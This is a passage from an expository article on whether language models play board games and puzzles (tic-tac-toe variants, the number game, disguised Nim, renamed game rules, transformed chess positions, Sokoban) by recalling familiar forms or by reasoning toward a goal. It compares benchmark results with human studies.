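| I | X threatens to win at E and at G. X wins. | Yes |
| D | O must take G and now threatens E. X takes E, which creates threats at F and I. X wins. | No |
| F | Wherever O goes, X can create two threats on the next turn. X wins. | No |
| E | O must take I, X must take F, and O must take D. A draw. | No |

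Mishra and colleagues call the accepted answers the optimal moves, but here they are only the quickest way to win. D and F also win, and only E gives up the win, but a model that looked further ahead and chose D or F would get no credit. The scores on fork questions may therefore understate how well the models play. A random player would choose an accepted answer 40% of the time and a winning move 80% of the time.

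A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In another question about the ordinary board, the 32-billion-parameter model LIMO chose the right cell, which was correct because it created a fork. But its written reasoning concluded that the opponent could still draw, so it had overlooked the fork.

### Results by game and type of move

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from January 2025, answered each question once. The other 26 models, all with openly available weights and between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, answered each question 16 times. QwQ-32B did best among them on the ordinary board. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

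| | Ordinary | Double | Cubes | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.9 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 75.8 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 79.6 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 75.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.0 | 78.1 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B: wins | 98.1 | 96.1 | 63.1 | 75.6 |
| QwQ-32B: blocks | 95.8 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 91.3 |
| QwQ-32B: forks | 82.4 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 36.8 |

On the ordinary board, a random player would be right at least 20% of the time. Two of the smallest models scored below 10%, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer, so their scores are poor evidence of how they choose moves.

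All 26 open models did worse on the double board than on the ordinary one, and so did DeepSeek-R1. Only o3-mini did better.

### What recall would predict for o3-mini

If o3-mini relied on recall of ordinary tic-tac-toe positions, its score should have fallen on the unfamiliar board. Instead, it rose by 3.4 percentage points. With about 100 questions per game and one answer to each, chance could easily produce a rise this small. But chance is unlikely to explain DeepSeek-R1's drop of 16.9 points, or the difference of about 20 points between the two models' changes. So we still have to explain why o3-mini's score didn't also fall.

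o3-mini may remember lines rather than whole positions. Every line on the double board is also a line on one of its three-by-three halves, so a player who has learned to complete a row with two marks and a gap can do so in either half without having seen the double board. But this version of the recall account is hard to test because it is compatible with both a drop and a rise.

Alternatively, o3-mini may not have remembered ordinary tic-tac-toe very well. A score of 79.6% is low for such a small game, even if the answer key rejects some good moves. If recall helped the model only a little on the ordinary board, losing that help on a new board would not hurt its play much.

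### Newness and difficulty

The double board is both new and bigger, and QwQ-32B's results by type of move help separate the effects of the two. Its scores for wins and blocks hardly changed from the ordinary board to the double one, while its score for forks fell by 31 points. If an unfamiliar board were enough to cause errors, the model should have missed more wins and blocks too.

Forks are harder to find because the player has to imagine a mark in each free cell and count the threats it would create. The double board has about twice as many free cells to check. If only one answer is correct, a random player finds it 20–25% of the time on the ordinary board and 11–13% on the double one. We would therefore expect even a player who had never seen either board to do somewhat worse on the double one.

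This doesn't rule out recall, because memory may help most with forks. Guides to ordinary tic-tac-toe teach particular forks, such as taking opposite corners, and a model could rely on these while working out simple wins and blocks for itself. The number-picking version of tic-tac-toe would be a fairer test, because it is no harder than the original.

The number of free cells doesn't fully explain the scores either. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on the squares than on the double board, although the squares game has more than twice as many free cells and looks less like tic-tac-toe. The cubes have the fewest free cells of the three new games, yet both DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had their lowest scores there.

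The trouble with the cubes may start with a misreading of the rule. "Four in the same plane" includes planes that cut diagonally through a cube, but a reader could easily think only of its faces. In one question, Alice holds A, C and E, and Bob holds B, I and K. Alice can win at G, because A, C, G and E lie in a diagonal plane, while Bob threatens to complete a face at F. A player who counted only faces would see no win for Alice and would sensibly block at F, which counts as a missed win under the answer key.

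QwQ-32B's results fit this explanation. It found 98% of the immediate wins on the ordinary board and 96% on the double board, but only 63% on the cubes. An immediate win takes no planning, so the model must have had trouble with the rule or with working out the cubes' layout from text. Asking whether A, C, G and E form a winning set could help separate these two problems, but *TTT-Bench* has no such comprehension check.

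Some errors on the ordinary board are also hard to blame on recall. EXAONE-Deep-2.4B, a small model from LG, blocked the opponent's line 98% of the time but completed its own only 78% of the time. It could evidently recognize a line with one cell missing, so perhaps it sometimes blocked a threat when it could have won. That would be a failure to put the goal of winning first, even under the ordinary rules.

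### Newer results

Nobody appears to have published *TTT-Bench* scores for the leading models of 2026. Those models would probably do much better than DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, but the questions and answers have been public since 2025, so they could have been in the training data. New questions would avoid this problem, and the program can generate them easily. Researchers could also test models whose training text is public and search that text for similar games. *Instella* (2025) describes a small model of this kind and reports testing it on *TTT-Bench* without training it on similar games.

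The most detailed recent study of the four games, *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026), also uses a small model, Qwen3-8B, tested on 200 positions per game. The prompts listed every winning set for the cubes, including the diagonal ones, so the model didn't have to guess what counted as a plane. The study also changed the squares game slightly by allowing larger tilted squares.

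Reasoning before answering clearly improved the model's accuracy on the ordinary board, but on the three new boards it helped little or lowered it. Step-by-step reasoning had likewise helped GPT-4 mainly on the normal chessboard, not on the swapped one. Reasoning may help the model only when the material is familiar. A model with only 8 billion parameters may also lose track of a larger board, however long it reasons.

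Reasoning also reduced the variety of moves in 21 of 24 comparisons across the original model and its further-trained versions, often without improving the moves. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a weak preference for a move and then reinforces it with each justification. That preference could come from recall, or it could be arbitrary.

Ordinary tic-tac-toe isn't necessarily easy for language models either. Even with an optimized prompt, Qwen3-8B played it worse than a program that only completes its own lines and blocks the opponent's. In August 2026, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* reported that models handled Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, more reliably than tic-tac-toe. Nim has a short formula for the best move, which may be easier to apply than remembered positions.

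### How people play a game for the first time

Mishra and colleagues say that people can play these games effortlessly from a young age, but they tested only models. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 games in which players place pieces on a grid. Nearly all the games were new to the participants. Some had larger boards or required longer rows, while others let one player start with two pieces or didn't count diagonals. In ten of the 121 games, a player who completed a row lost.

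In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of several games and estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. They had to think about each game for at least a minute and could try out moves on an empty board. In another experiment, 302 people played 1,808 matches against one another. Each person played five of the new games once, plus ordinary tic-tac-toe, and received 50 cents per win.

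The researchers compared people's judgments and moves with those of a computer model they call the *Intuitive Gamer*. It looks only one move ahead and favours moves that extend its own row, block the opponent's or lie near the centre. To evaluate a whole game, it plays about six games against itself and averages the results.

Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, give an early version of the formula that scores each move:

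value = 2^(1 − *d*) + 2^*own* + 2^*blocked*

Here *d* is the distance from the centre, scaled from 0 at the centre to 1 in a corner. *Own* is the length of the longest unbroken row that the move gives the player, counting only rows that still have room to reach the winning length. *Blocked* is the length of the longest such row that the opponent could have made by moving there, minus a half because people tend to value attack over defence. A winning move adds 1 to *own*, and a move that stops an immediate win doesn't lose the half. The model then picks a move at random with probability proportional to e^value, so it usually, but not always, plays a move with a high value.

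We can apply this formula to the *TTT-Bench* question worked above, in which X can force a win with any move except the centre:

- The centre scores 2 + 4 + 2.8 = 8.8. It is central, makes a row of two with A and stops O from making a row of two with C.
- The corner G scores only 1 + 4 + 1.4 = 6.4. It makes a row of two with H, but the formula considers only the longest row, so it gives no credit for creating two threats at once.

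The model therefore plays the centre about 74% of the time, which leads only to a draw. It gives one of the two accepted answers about 13% of the time, compared with 40% for a random player. Its moves follow from the rules and the objective, but it does worse than chance on this question because it can't detect forks.

Most of the language models shown in a similar example made the same kind of mistake. They took the centre of the ordinary board, which led to a draw, when a fork would have won. They may have remembered the advice to take the centre, but the formula also chooses the centre there about 90% of the time. Mishra and colleagues point out that the move blocks a possible fork by the opponent. So the mistake could come from recall or from goal-directed play that doesn't look far enough ahead.

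### How well the model fits people

The Intuitive Gamer model predicted people's judgments almost as well as possible. Its R², the share of the variation in judgments between games that it accounted for, was 0.81, about the same as the agreement between two halves of the human participants (0.82). A model that played at random reached 0.47, and an "expert" model that looked about five moves ahead reached 0.65. The expert model predicted the games' true results better than the Intuitive Gamer did.

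The Intuitive Gamer also explained people's moves better than the expert and random models did in 37 of the 41 games. On average, it gave people's actual moves about 1.7 times the probability that the expert model gave them, and about twice the probability of a random choice. The fit got worse when the researchers removed either the attacking or the defensive part of the formula. This is good evidence that people were trying both to win and to stop their opponents from winning.

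But they didn't always play well. On crowded boards, some missed an immediate win or failed to block one. Zhang and colleagues found that before judging a game, many participants tried it out from the empty board to the end, often with moves far from the best. In one case, the participant didn't find that a player could guarantee a draw by starting in the centre and then mirroring the opponent. These people understood the objective and pursued it, but a test that counted only good moves would have given them a low score.

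The evidence is limited because a formula can predict moves without describing how people choose them. The fit was also weaker for games in which completing a row loses. Late in a game, models that look further ahead predicted moves about as well as the Intuitive Gamer, perhaps because people calculate more when few moves are left. The participants also knew similar games, so their preference for the centre could come partly from experience with tic-tac-toe. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the new games they studied belonged to a familiar genre.

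### Language models' judgments of the same games

The same group gave the 121 games to language models. In Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, the models received nearly the same instructions as the human participants and judged each game 20 times. For 78 games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. The table shows how well each set of judgments matched it:

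| | R² with perfect play | Judgments close to the true result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 | 60% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 0.38 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.43 | 64% |
| People | 0.62 | 69% |
| o3 | 0.71 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88% |
| Simulated random play | 0.39 | 57% |
| Simulated expert play | 0.87 | 92% |

GPT-4 judged the games no better than simulations in which both sides moved at random, while GPT-5, in 2025, judged them more accurately than people did. Most of the games had never been published, so GPT-5 can't have remembered all the answers. It might have used general knowledge, for example that games requiring a long row to win usually end in a draw.

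GPT-5 was closer than o3 to perfect play but further from people's judgments. Agreement with people is a poor measure of how well a model understands a game, because a model that analyzes the game better can avoid typical human mistakes.

OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning, but the researchers could read DeepSeek-R1's. That model sometimes simulated a game move by move, but more often it compared the game with others it knew or tried to calculate the result. Such comparisons use remembered knowledge, but they can still help a player pursuing a new goal. The amount of written reasoning didn't vary measurably with the number of rules that differed from ordinary tic-tac-toe. If the models could recall the answers for familiar games, they might have needed less reasoning for those.

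These results concern judgments, not moves. A model may know that the first player should win but be unable to find the winning moves, or it may play well but misjudge who has the advantage.

### Three familiar games and three look-alikes

An informal tournament in 2025 compared how people and language models played familiar and invented games. Its organizer paired chess, Go on a nine-by-nine board, and Connect 4 with three invented games called Fantastical Chess, Shove, and Hugs and Kisses. The invented games resembled the familiar ones and seemed about as complex, but skill at one kind was not meant to carry over to the other.

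Four OpenAI models, a random player and a human side made up of the organizer's friends and family took part. Each side played every other side once at each game, which makes 90 games in total. A win earned one point and a draw half a point, so the maximum in each column is 5:

| | Chess | Fantastical Chess | Go | Shove | Connect 4 | Hugs and Kisses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
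| People | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Random player | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

GPT-5 scored 13 points at the familiar games and 14 at the invented ones, and GPT-4.1 scored 4.5 and 9.5. The organizer had expected the models to do worse at the invented games, because they couldn't have memorized strategies for them. The people scored 14 at the familiar games and 9.5 at the invented ones, mostly because they lost nearly all their games of Hugs and Kisses.

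Tournament points, however, measure only relative strength. If every side played worse at the invented games, the totals could stay the same. The random player is a useful comparison because familiarity with a game doesn't affect how it plays. Its score rose from 3 points to 5, which might mean that its opponents played worse. But a difference of two games could easily be luck, and random moves may work better in some games than in others.

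The people were also beginners at the familiar games. Most had never played chess, so they had little experience that a rule change could make less useful. Several made early mistakes in the invented games, then worked out a better strategy during the same game. One kept destroying her own pieces in Shove until she understood the game, then came back to win, so her first few moves were a very poor measure of her ability.

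Even in chess, GPT-5's training seems to have helped it little after the opening. It began with sensible moves, but then tried for hours to checkmate another model with a queen and a knight and failed. It finally won by promoting a pawn to a second queen. If the tournament were repeated, today's stronger models could show an advantage at the familiar games that GPT-5 did not have.

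## The same game in disguise

Disguising a known game changes only its appearance, whereas a new board changes what a player has to work out. Worse play on a disguised game is therefore easier to attribute to recall that depends on the game's usual form. But a player who recognizes the game can still remember its answers. The games that Collins and colleagues used were mostly unpublished, so there were no answers to remember.

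### Tic-tac-toe with numbers

The best-known disguise is the number game, in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9. A player wins by holding any three numbers that add up to 15, even if they hold others too. If nobody does, the game is a draw.

Exactly eight sets of three different numbers add up to 15: 1-5-9, 1-6-8, 2-4-9, 2-5-8, 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 3-5-7 and 4-5-6. Tic-tac-toe has eight winning lines, and a magic square (on the left) puts each set on one of them:

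```
2 7 6        X X .
9 5 1        O X .
4 3 8        . . O
```

The board on the right shows a game in progress. X began with 5 and O replied with 9. X then took 2, threatening to make 2 + 5 + 8, so O had to take 8. Now X has taken 7 and can win with either 6 (2 + 7 + 6) or 3 (7 + 5 + 3). O can block only one, so X wins.

O's mistake was taking 9. On the square, 9 is a side, and answering the centre with a side instead of a corner loses against best play. Someone who sees only the numbers has no obvious reason to avoid 9, and may even like it because it is large and gets closer to 15. A corner is better because it holds an even number, and each even number belongs to three of the eight sets that add up to 15. The centre, 5, belongs to four, and the other odd numbers belong to only two each.

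People find the number game much harder than the board game. Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, had 80 students play one of four versions against a computer that never lost. Players won by taking three circles in a straight line in one version, three numbers that added up to 15 in another, and three circles that contained a common shape or a common colour in the other two. The computer always opened with an even number or its equivalent. To draw, a student had to answer with 5, then take any odd number and block every threat. Far more students learned to do this reliably with lines than with numbers.

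Students may have remembered tic-tac-toe when they saw the lines. But they also did better with colours than with numbers, and neither of those versions looks like tic-tac-toe. Some of the difficulty with numbers therefore probably came from having to add them mentally, whereas students could see a shared colour at a glance. A disguise can make a game harder to work out, so worse play in a disguised game doesn't have to mean that the player can't use remembered moves.

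People also rarely discover the magic square unaided. Dou, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing different levels of interaction constraints for deriving visual problem isomorphs*, gave students 20 minutes to find a strategy for the number game. One of the 20 students who could only think about the game found the square, compared with nine of another 20 who had nine numbered cards and a space just big enough to lay them out in a grid. Language models have an advantage because they have probably read about the magic square.

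### Four disguises

Jakub Rada and Viliam Lisý tested nine language models on disguised tic-tac-toe in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (August 2026). They used four disguises:

- *Letters* keeps the usual board but replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the name of the game.
- *Numbers* is the number game.
- *Plus 5* adds 5 to every number, so players claim numbers from 6 to 14 and need three that add up to 30.
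- *River* is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in three jumps. Players claim jump lengths from 1 to 9 and win with three that add up to 15.

Each model played 100 games of each version against a program that never makes a mistake, and moved first in half of them. The table gives the percentage of optimal moves. The last two columns give the percentage of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

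| Model | Plain | Letters | Numbers | Plus 5 | River | Named it: plus 5 | Named it: river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 | 42.4 | 48.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 | 53.9 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 58.1 | 85.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 | 63.3 | 43.5 |
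| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 41.4 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 27.7 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 43.5 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.7 | 97.8 |

These percentages make the play look better than it was. The researchers left out positions in which every move leads to the same result. The opponent never errs, so one mistake loses the game and the model's later moves aren't counted. A game can therefore contain at most one counted mistake. GPT-5 nano's 88.0% on the plain board corresponds to 22 losses in 100 games, and its 78.5% on the plus-5 version to about 37.

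Replacing the letters, much like changing the symbols on a Sokoban map, made almost no difference. None of the nine models did worse with numbers than on the plain board, although people find the numbers much harder. Rada and Lisý suggest that the models knew the magic square from training. Another possible reason is that people can see a line on a board, while a model that receives the board as text has to work out which cells form one, which may be no easier than adding three small numbers.

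GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS had the most trouble with the plus-5 version, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 played that version better than the plain game but lost more than 20 percentage points on the river version. If the models depended on remembered positions in their usual form, the less familiar disguises should hurt the same models each time. The river story uses the same numbers and required sum as the number game, so the story itself may have caused the problem. A reader could easily take a player's first three lengths as the three jumps. A player who has claimed 2, 9 and 5 would then seem to have overshot the far bank, but can still win by claiming 8, since 2 + 5 + 8 = 15. Asking the models whether this player can still win would reveal such a misreading.

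### When the model recognizes the game

A model that recognizes tic-tac-toe can place the numbers on the magic square, recall a good move for the resulting board and convert it back into a number. Rada and Lisý therefore write that their disguises "do not cleanly separate" reasoning from recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any version and named tic-tac-toe in most of its summaries, so its perfect score could come from either reasoning or recall.

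The researchers therefore looked for cases where a model played well without recognizing the game. They reason that if faulty recall caused the models' mistakes, a model should make more of them when it no longer recognizes the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its summaries of the plus-5 game, yet it made about two mistakes in 100 games, so it must also have played almost perfectly when it didn't name the game.

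This is the study's best evidence that a model can play well without recalling tic-tac-toe positions, but it isn't conclusive. A model may recognize the game without mentioning it. It could also subtract 5 from every number and use a remembered list of sets that add up to 15, without thinking of tic-tac-toe. It would then be recalling a fact about numbers, but it would still have to work out its move.

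Whether a summary names tic-tac-toe is also a questionable measure of recognition. GPT-5 mini named the game in 36.4% of its summaries when only the letters had changed, but in 85.9% when the game was about a river. It probably didn't find the three-by-three grid harder to recognize than the river version. More likely, the model mentions tic-tac-toe when it needs the comparison to make sense of the rules, and leaves it out when the rules already describe the grid.

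Researchers could test this more directly by telling the model in half of the games that the rules are equivalent to tic-tac-toe. If recall helps, this hint should improve play most in the disguises the model rarely recognizes. The hint might also clear up a misreading of the rules, so they would need a comprehension check here too.

Even where their moves stayed good, the models wrote more per move when the game was disguised. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 2,245 tokens per move on the plain board, 5,767 in the plus-5 version and 8,825 in the river story. GPT-5.4 averaged 807 on the plain board and 3,588 in the river story. The models ran at high reasoning effort where the setting existed, so a test that allowed less reasoning might show larger drops in move quality. On the plain board, 88.0% of GPT-5 nano's moves were optimal at high effort, but only 73.1% were at low effort.

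One result on the plain board might also point to recall. GPT-OSS failed to give a valid move in 8 games against the perfect opponent and in 23 against a weaker search program. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker program's occasional mistakes led to positions the model had seen less often in training. An opponent that moved at random should have produced even rarer positions, but GPT-OSS failed in only 7 games against it, perhaps because those games ended sooner and gave it fewer chances to fail. The pattern is still weak evidence of recall, especially since none of the other eight models showed it.

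### Remembering a method instead of a move

Rada and Lisý also disguised Nim. In their version, players take any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object loses. The piles start with 1, 3, 5 and 7 objects, or 001, 011, 101 and 111 in binary. Each column of digits contains an even number of ones, so the player to move loses against best play. The same check works for any position until only piles of one object remain.

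In the disguises, players dimmed light bulbs, helped characters escape across a grid, or added objects to piles until the piles reached fixed sizes. The version with added objects was the hardest, but 91.7% of GPT-OSS's moves were still optimal, down from 98.0%. GPT-5.4 named Nim in about three quarters of its summaries of that version and made no mistakes.

Recognizing Nim is less of a problem for the test than recognizing tic-tac-toe. A model that remembers the binary method still has to apply it to the current piles to find a move that leaves the opponent in a losing position. It uses knowledge from training, but its choice depends on the consequences of the move, as goal-directed play requires.

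### Renamed rules in formal logic

Rada and Lisý disguised two simple games with stories and numbers. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, disguised 35 games by changing only the names in their rules. The rules were in Game Description Language, a formal logic that researchers use to give programs the rules of games they haven't met before. A rule of tic-tac-toe might look like this:

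```
(<= (next (cell ?m ?n x))
    (does xplayer (mark ?m ?n)))
```

It means that a cell holds an x in the next state of the game if player X has just marked it. *Next* and *does* are fixed parts of the language. *Cell* and *mark* are names that the author of the rules picked, and a program that follows the logic would work equally well with any others. The researchers replaced such names in three ways:

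| Original | Numbered placeholder | Invented compound of ordinary words | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell | term12 | openvessel | AoinIj6 |
| opponent | term14 | calmcompass | Uivv5E |

The models received the complete rules and a sequence of five moves, and had to list every fact that would hold afterwards. The table gives the percentage of lists that were exactly right:

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Ordinary words | Random strings |
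|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones might do much better.

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline "mild". That description is defensible for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, where the drop of 9 percentage points was not statistically significant. It fits GPT-OSS poorly, since that model lost about four fifths of its exact predictions with placeholders and nearly all of them with ordinary words.

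The word fits better with the researchers' other measure, which gives credit for partly correct lists:

overlap = facts in both lists / facts in either list

If a state has ten facts and a model predicts nine of them plus one false one, the prediction isn't exact, but the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average overlap hardly changed, from 0.865 with the original names to between 0.822 and 0.898 with the replacements. GPT-OSS's average fell from 0.688 to between 0.237 and 0.345, so its drop was large by this measure too.

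New names hide both which game is being played and what each rule is about. If GPT-OSS had mainly lost its recall of well-known games, those games should account for most of the drop. Its rate of exact predictions fell from 60% to between 0% and 5% on Connect Four, but it also fell from 90% to 0% under all three replacements on *cittaceot*, a game few people have heard of. Readable names therefore probably helped the model follow rules in general, much as they help programmers follow code.

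The three replacements also had different effects. Ordinary words hurt the performance of both Gemini models and GPT-OSS more than random strings did. All the replacements hide the original meaning, but ordinary words such as "openvessel" also suggest a wrong one. A model can easily confuse placeholders such as *term12* and *term13*.

Like the test with swapped knights and bishops, this test doesn't show whether a model can pursue a goal. In the renamed games, the researchers supplied the moves, and the model only had to work out their effects. In a separate task with the original names, models chose five moves themselves, but the prompt allowed random legal moves.

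### Rules that the models silently repaired

In one game, *farmers*, common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows a new kind of goods should no longer have the old kind, but the written rules don't remove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out this omission when the researchers asked whether the rules contained mistakes. But during the experiment, the models predicted states as if the missing rules were there.

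This closely resembles a default-game error, since the models followed the rules they expected instead of the ones in force. It happened even though Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the difference when asked. Similarly, GPT-4 could locate the swapped knights and bishops but still misjudged the openings. But we can't tell whether the expectation came from a remembered version of the game or from general ideas about trade.

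The Gemini models often made a similar mistake in two small versions of checkers. The starting state lists both black and white squares, but no rule carries the white squares over to the next state, so under the logic of the language they disappear after the first move. The models that kept them may have been relying on their familiarity with ordinary checkerboards.

New names should have reduced this mistake if names such as "checkers" had triggered it, but in the smallest version Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted none of the five-move states exactly, with either the original names or any of the replacements. On ordinary checkers, it got 65% right with the original names and between 50% and 95% with the new ones. These scores don't identify the individual errors, but they suggest that the model was relying on a general assumption, sensible in most games but wrong here, that things stay where they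 are until something moves them.

### Turning the chessboard around

A chess position can be disguised without renaming anything, because some changes leave it just as good for each side. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used such changes to test six models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models rated positions in centipawns from White's point of view and then rated altered versions, but did not choose moves.

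Not every change that looks harmless preserves the value of a position:

| Change | When the value stays the same |
|---|---|
| Colour swap: flip the board top to bottom and exchange the colours, the turn and the castling rights | Always, except that White's advantage becomes Black's, so the sign changes |
| Mirror: exchange left and right | If neither side can still castle |
| Half-turn: rotate the board by 180° and keep the colours | If neither side can still castle and there are no pawns |

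Pawns rule out the half-turn because they move in only one direction. A white pawn on a7 is one step from becoming a queen, but a half-turn puts it on h2, back on its starting rank. Castling rules out the mirror because the king ends up on the d-file, and the ordinary rules only allow castling from the e-file.

The researchers removed all pawns before rotating positions, but they left some castling rights in place. In 223 of the 500 rotated pairs and 349 of the 500 mirrored pairs, the original position included castling rights that its counterpart couldn't have. To limit the effect of this, they kept only pairs whose positions Stockfish rated within 80 centipawns of each other. The paired positions are therefore nearly but not exactly equivalent.

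Hu and colleagues called two ratings consistent if they differed by no more than 300 centipawns, after allowing for the change of sign in colour swaps. Depending on the model, 32% to 77% of the colour-swapped pairs and 27% to 76% of the mirrored pairs were consistent. In one colour-swapped pair, Stockfish rated the original at −447, a clear advantage for Black, and the swapped version at +425. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450 for both, which was close to Stockfish's rating of the original but gave the advantage to the wrong side in the swapped version.

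After the half-turn, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. The main problem seems to have been reading the board. The models declined to give a number in 1,367 of 3,000 requests to rate a rotated position, and nearly all of these answers described the legal position as illegal or impossible. In 818 cases, the model claimed that one side had more than one king. Before the rotation, the models had declined only 355 times.

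A half-turn usually puts the white king near the top of the board, where a FEN string normally lists Black's pieces. The models may have expected a black king there. If so, they would be depending on familiar text, but this would affect how they read the position, before they choose a move. In contrast, rotating mazes had no significant effect on GPT-OSS-20B. A maze has no standard orientation, so a rotated one probably looks no stranger than the original.

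### Averages that leave out the failures

The half-turn results also show how averages can mislead. Hu and colleagues calculated the average difference between the two ratings only from pairs in which both were ordinary numbers. They left out refusals, failed requests and ratings above 10,000 centipawns in either direction, which the prompt reserved for forced checkmates:

| Model | Average difference (centipawns) | Pairs in the average | Consistent pairs out of 500 |
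|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 366 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 48 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 50 | 18 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 32 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 87 | 45 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 104 | 53 |

GPT-5.1 looks by far the worst in the first column, but it was consistent on more pairs than DeepSeek Chat. Its average is high mainly because it usually gave both positions ordinary ratings, so its failures stayed in the calculation. For 274 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed a forced checkmate in at least one position, and none of those pairs counted toward its average. Hu and colleagues point this out and recommend reporting the outcome of every request.

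Pleiss and colleagues instead included failures at a fixed penalty. Neither approach is wrong, but an average is hard to interpret unless the researchers report how many failures there were and how they treated them.

The share of consistent pairs also has a weakness, because it uses the same limit of 300 centipawns for every position, even when one side is far ahead. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,900 centipawns count as inconsistent, although they differ by less than half a percentage point in Win%. Boards without pawns can easily be this one-sided, so some of the failures may be harmless. The refusals and the imaginary kings are better evidence that the half-turn caused real trouble.

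Ordinary variation between answers is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers asked for each rating only once, so they couldn't measure this variation directly. But they also had GPT-5.1 rate positions written both as FEN strings and as plain lists of which piece stood where. Its two ratings were consistent in 97.4% of these pairs, compared with 2.8% after the half-turn. The comparison is imperfect because the lists described positions from ordinary games, while the researchers rotated boards that were already strange.

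That strangeness also limits what we can learn about recall from the study. The colour-swapped, mirrored and rotated positions all came from random play, so the models probably had no remembered ratings for the originals. Researchers could test for recall of moves by swapping the colours in well-known openings and asking for the best move. After 1. e4 c5, for example, White usually plays 2. Nf3. In the colour-swapped position, White has a pawn on c4, Black has one on e5, it is Black's turn, and the corresponding move is Nf6. Every legal move has an exact counterpart, so the position is no harder to calculate, but it should be far rarer in game records. If a model found the best moves in the originals but missed their counterparts, even though it could still say correctly where the pieces stood, it would be depending on the familiar form.

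## Sokoban and other games changed after training

Researchers who trained chess networks from scratch could choose every position in the training data. Researchers using a general-purpose model can get some of the same control by training it further on one version of a game and then testing it on another. They still don't know everything in the model's earlier training data, but they know exactly what data they added. Sokoban suits this method well because a program can generate and solve as many levels as the researchers need.

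### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, a worker moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it. The worker can't pull boxes or push them through walls, so some mistakes are permanent. This small level comes from *RAGEN* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025). P is the worker, X the box, O the target and # a wall:

```
######
#___O#
#__X_#
###P##
######
######
```

Four moves solve the level. Moving up pushes the box against the top wall, then left and up bring the worker to the box's left side, and right pushes it onto the target. If the worker instead walks around to the right of the box after the first push and pushes it left twice, the box ends up in the corner. The worker would have to stand inside a wall to push it out, so the level is lost.

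### New symbols and bigger levels

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters on levels like this one, with a six-by-six grid and one box. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts levels and training makes the answers that earned more reward more likely. They then tested it on two altered versions. One replaced the map symbols with letters such as W, G and C, and the other used an eight-by-eight grid with two boxes. The table shows the percentage of levels solved under four training set-ups:

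| Training set-up | Original levels | New symbols | Bigger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 21.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
| Without written reasoning | 20.7 | 26.2 | 2.7 |
| Up to 5 moves per turn | 28.1 | 25.8 | 6.3 |
| Up to 6 moves per turn | 33.6 | 31.6 | 6.6 |

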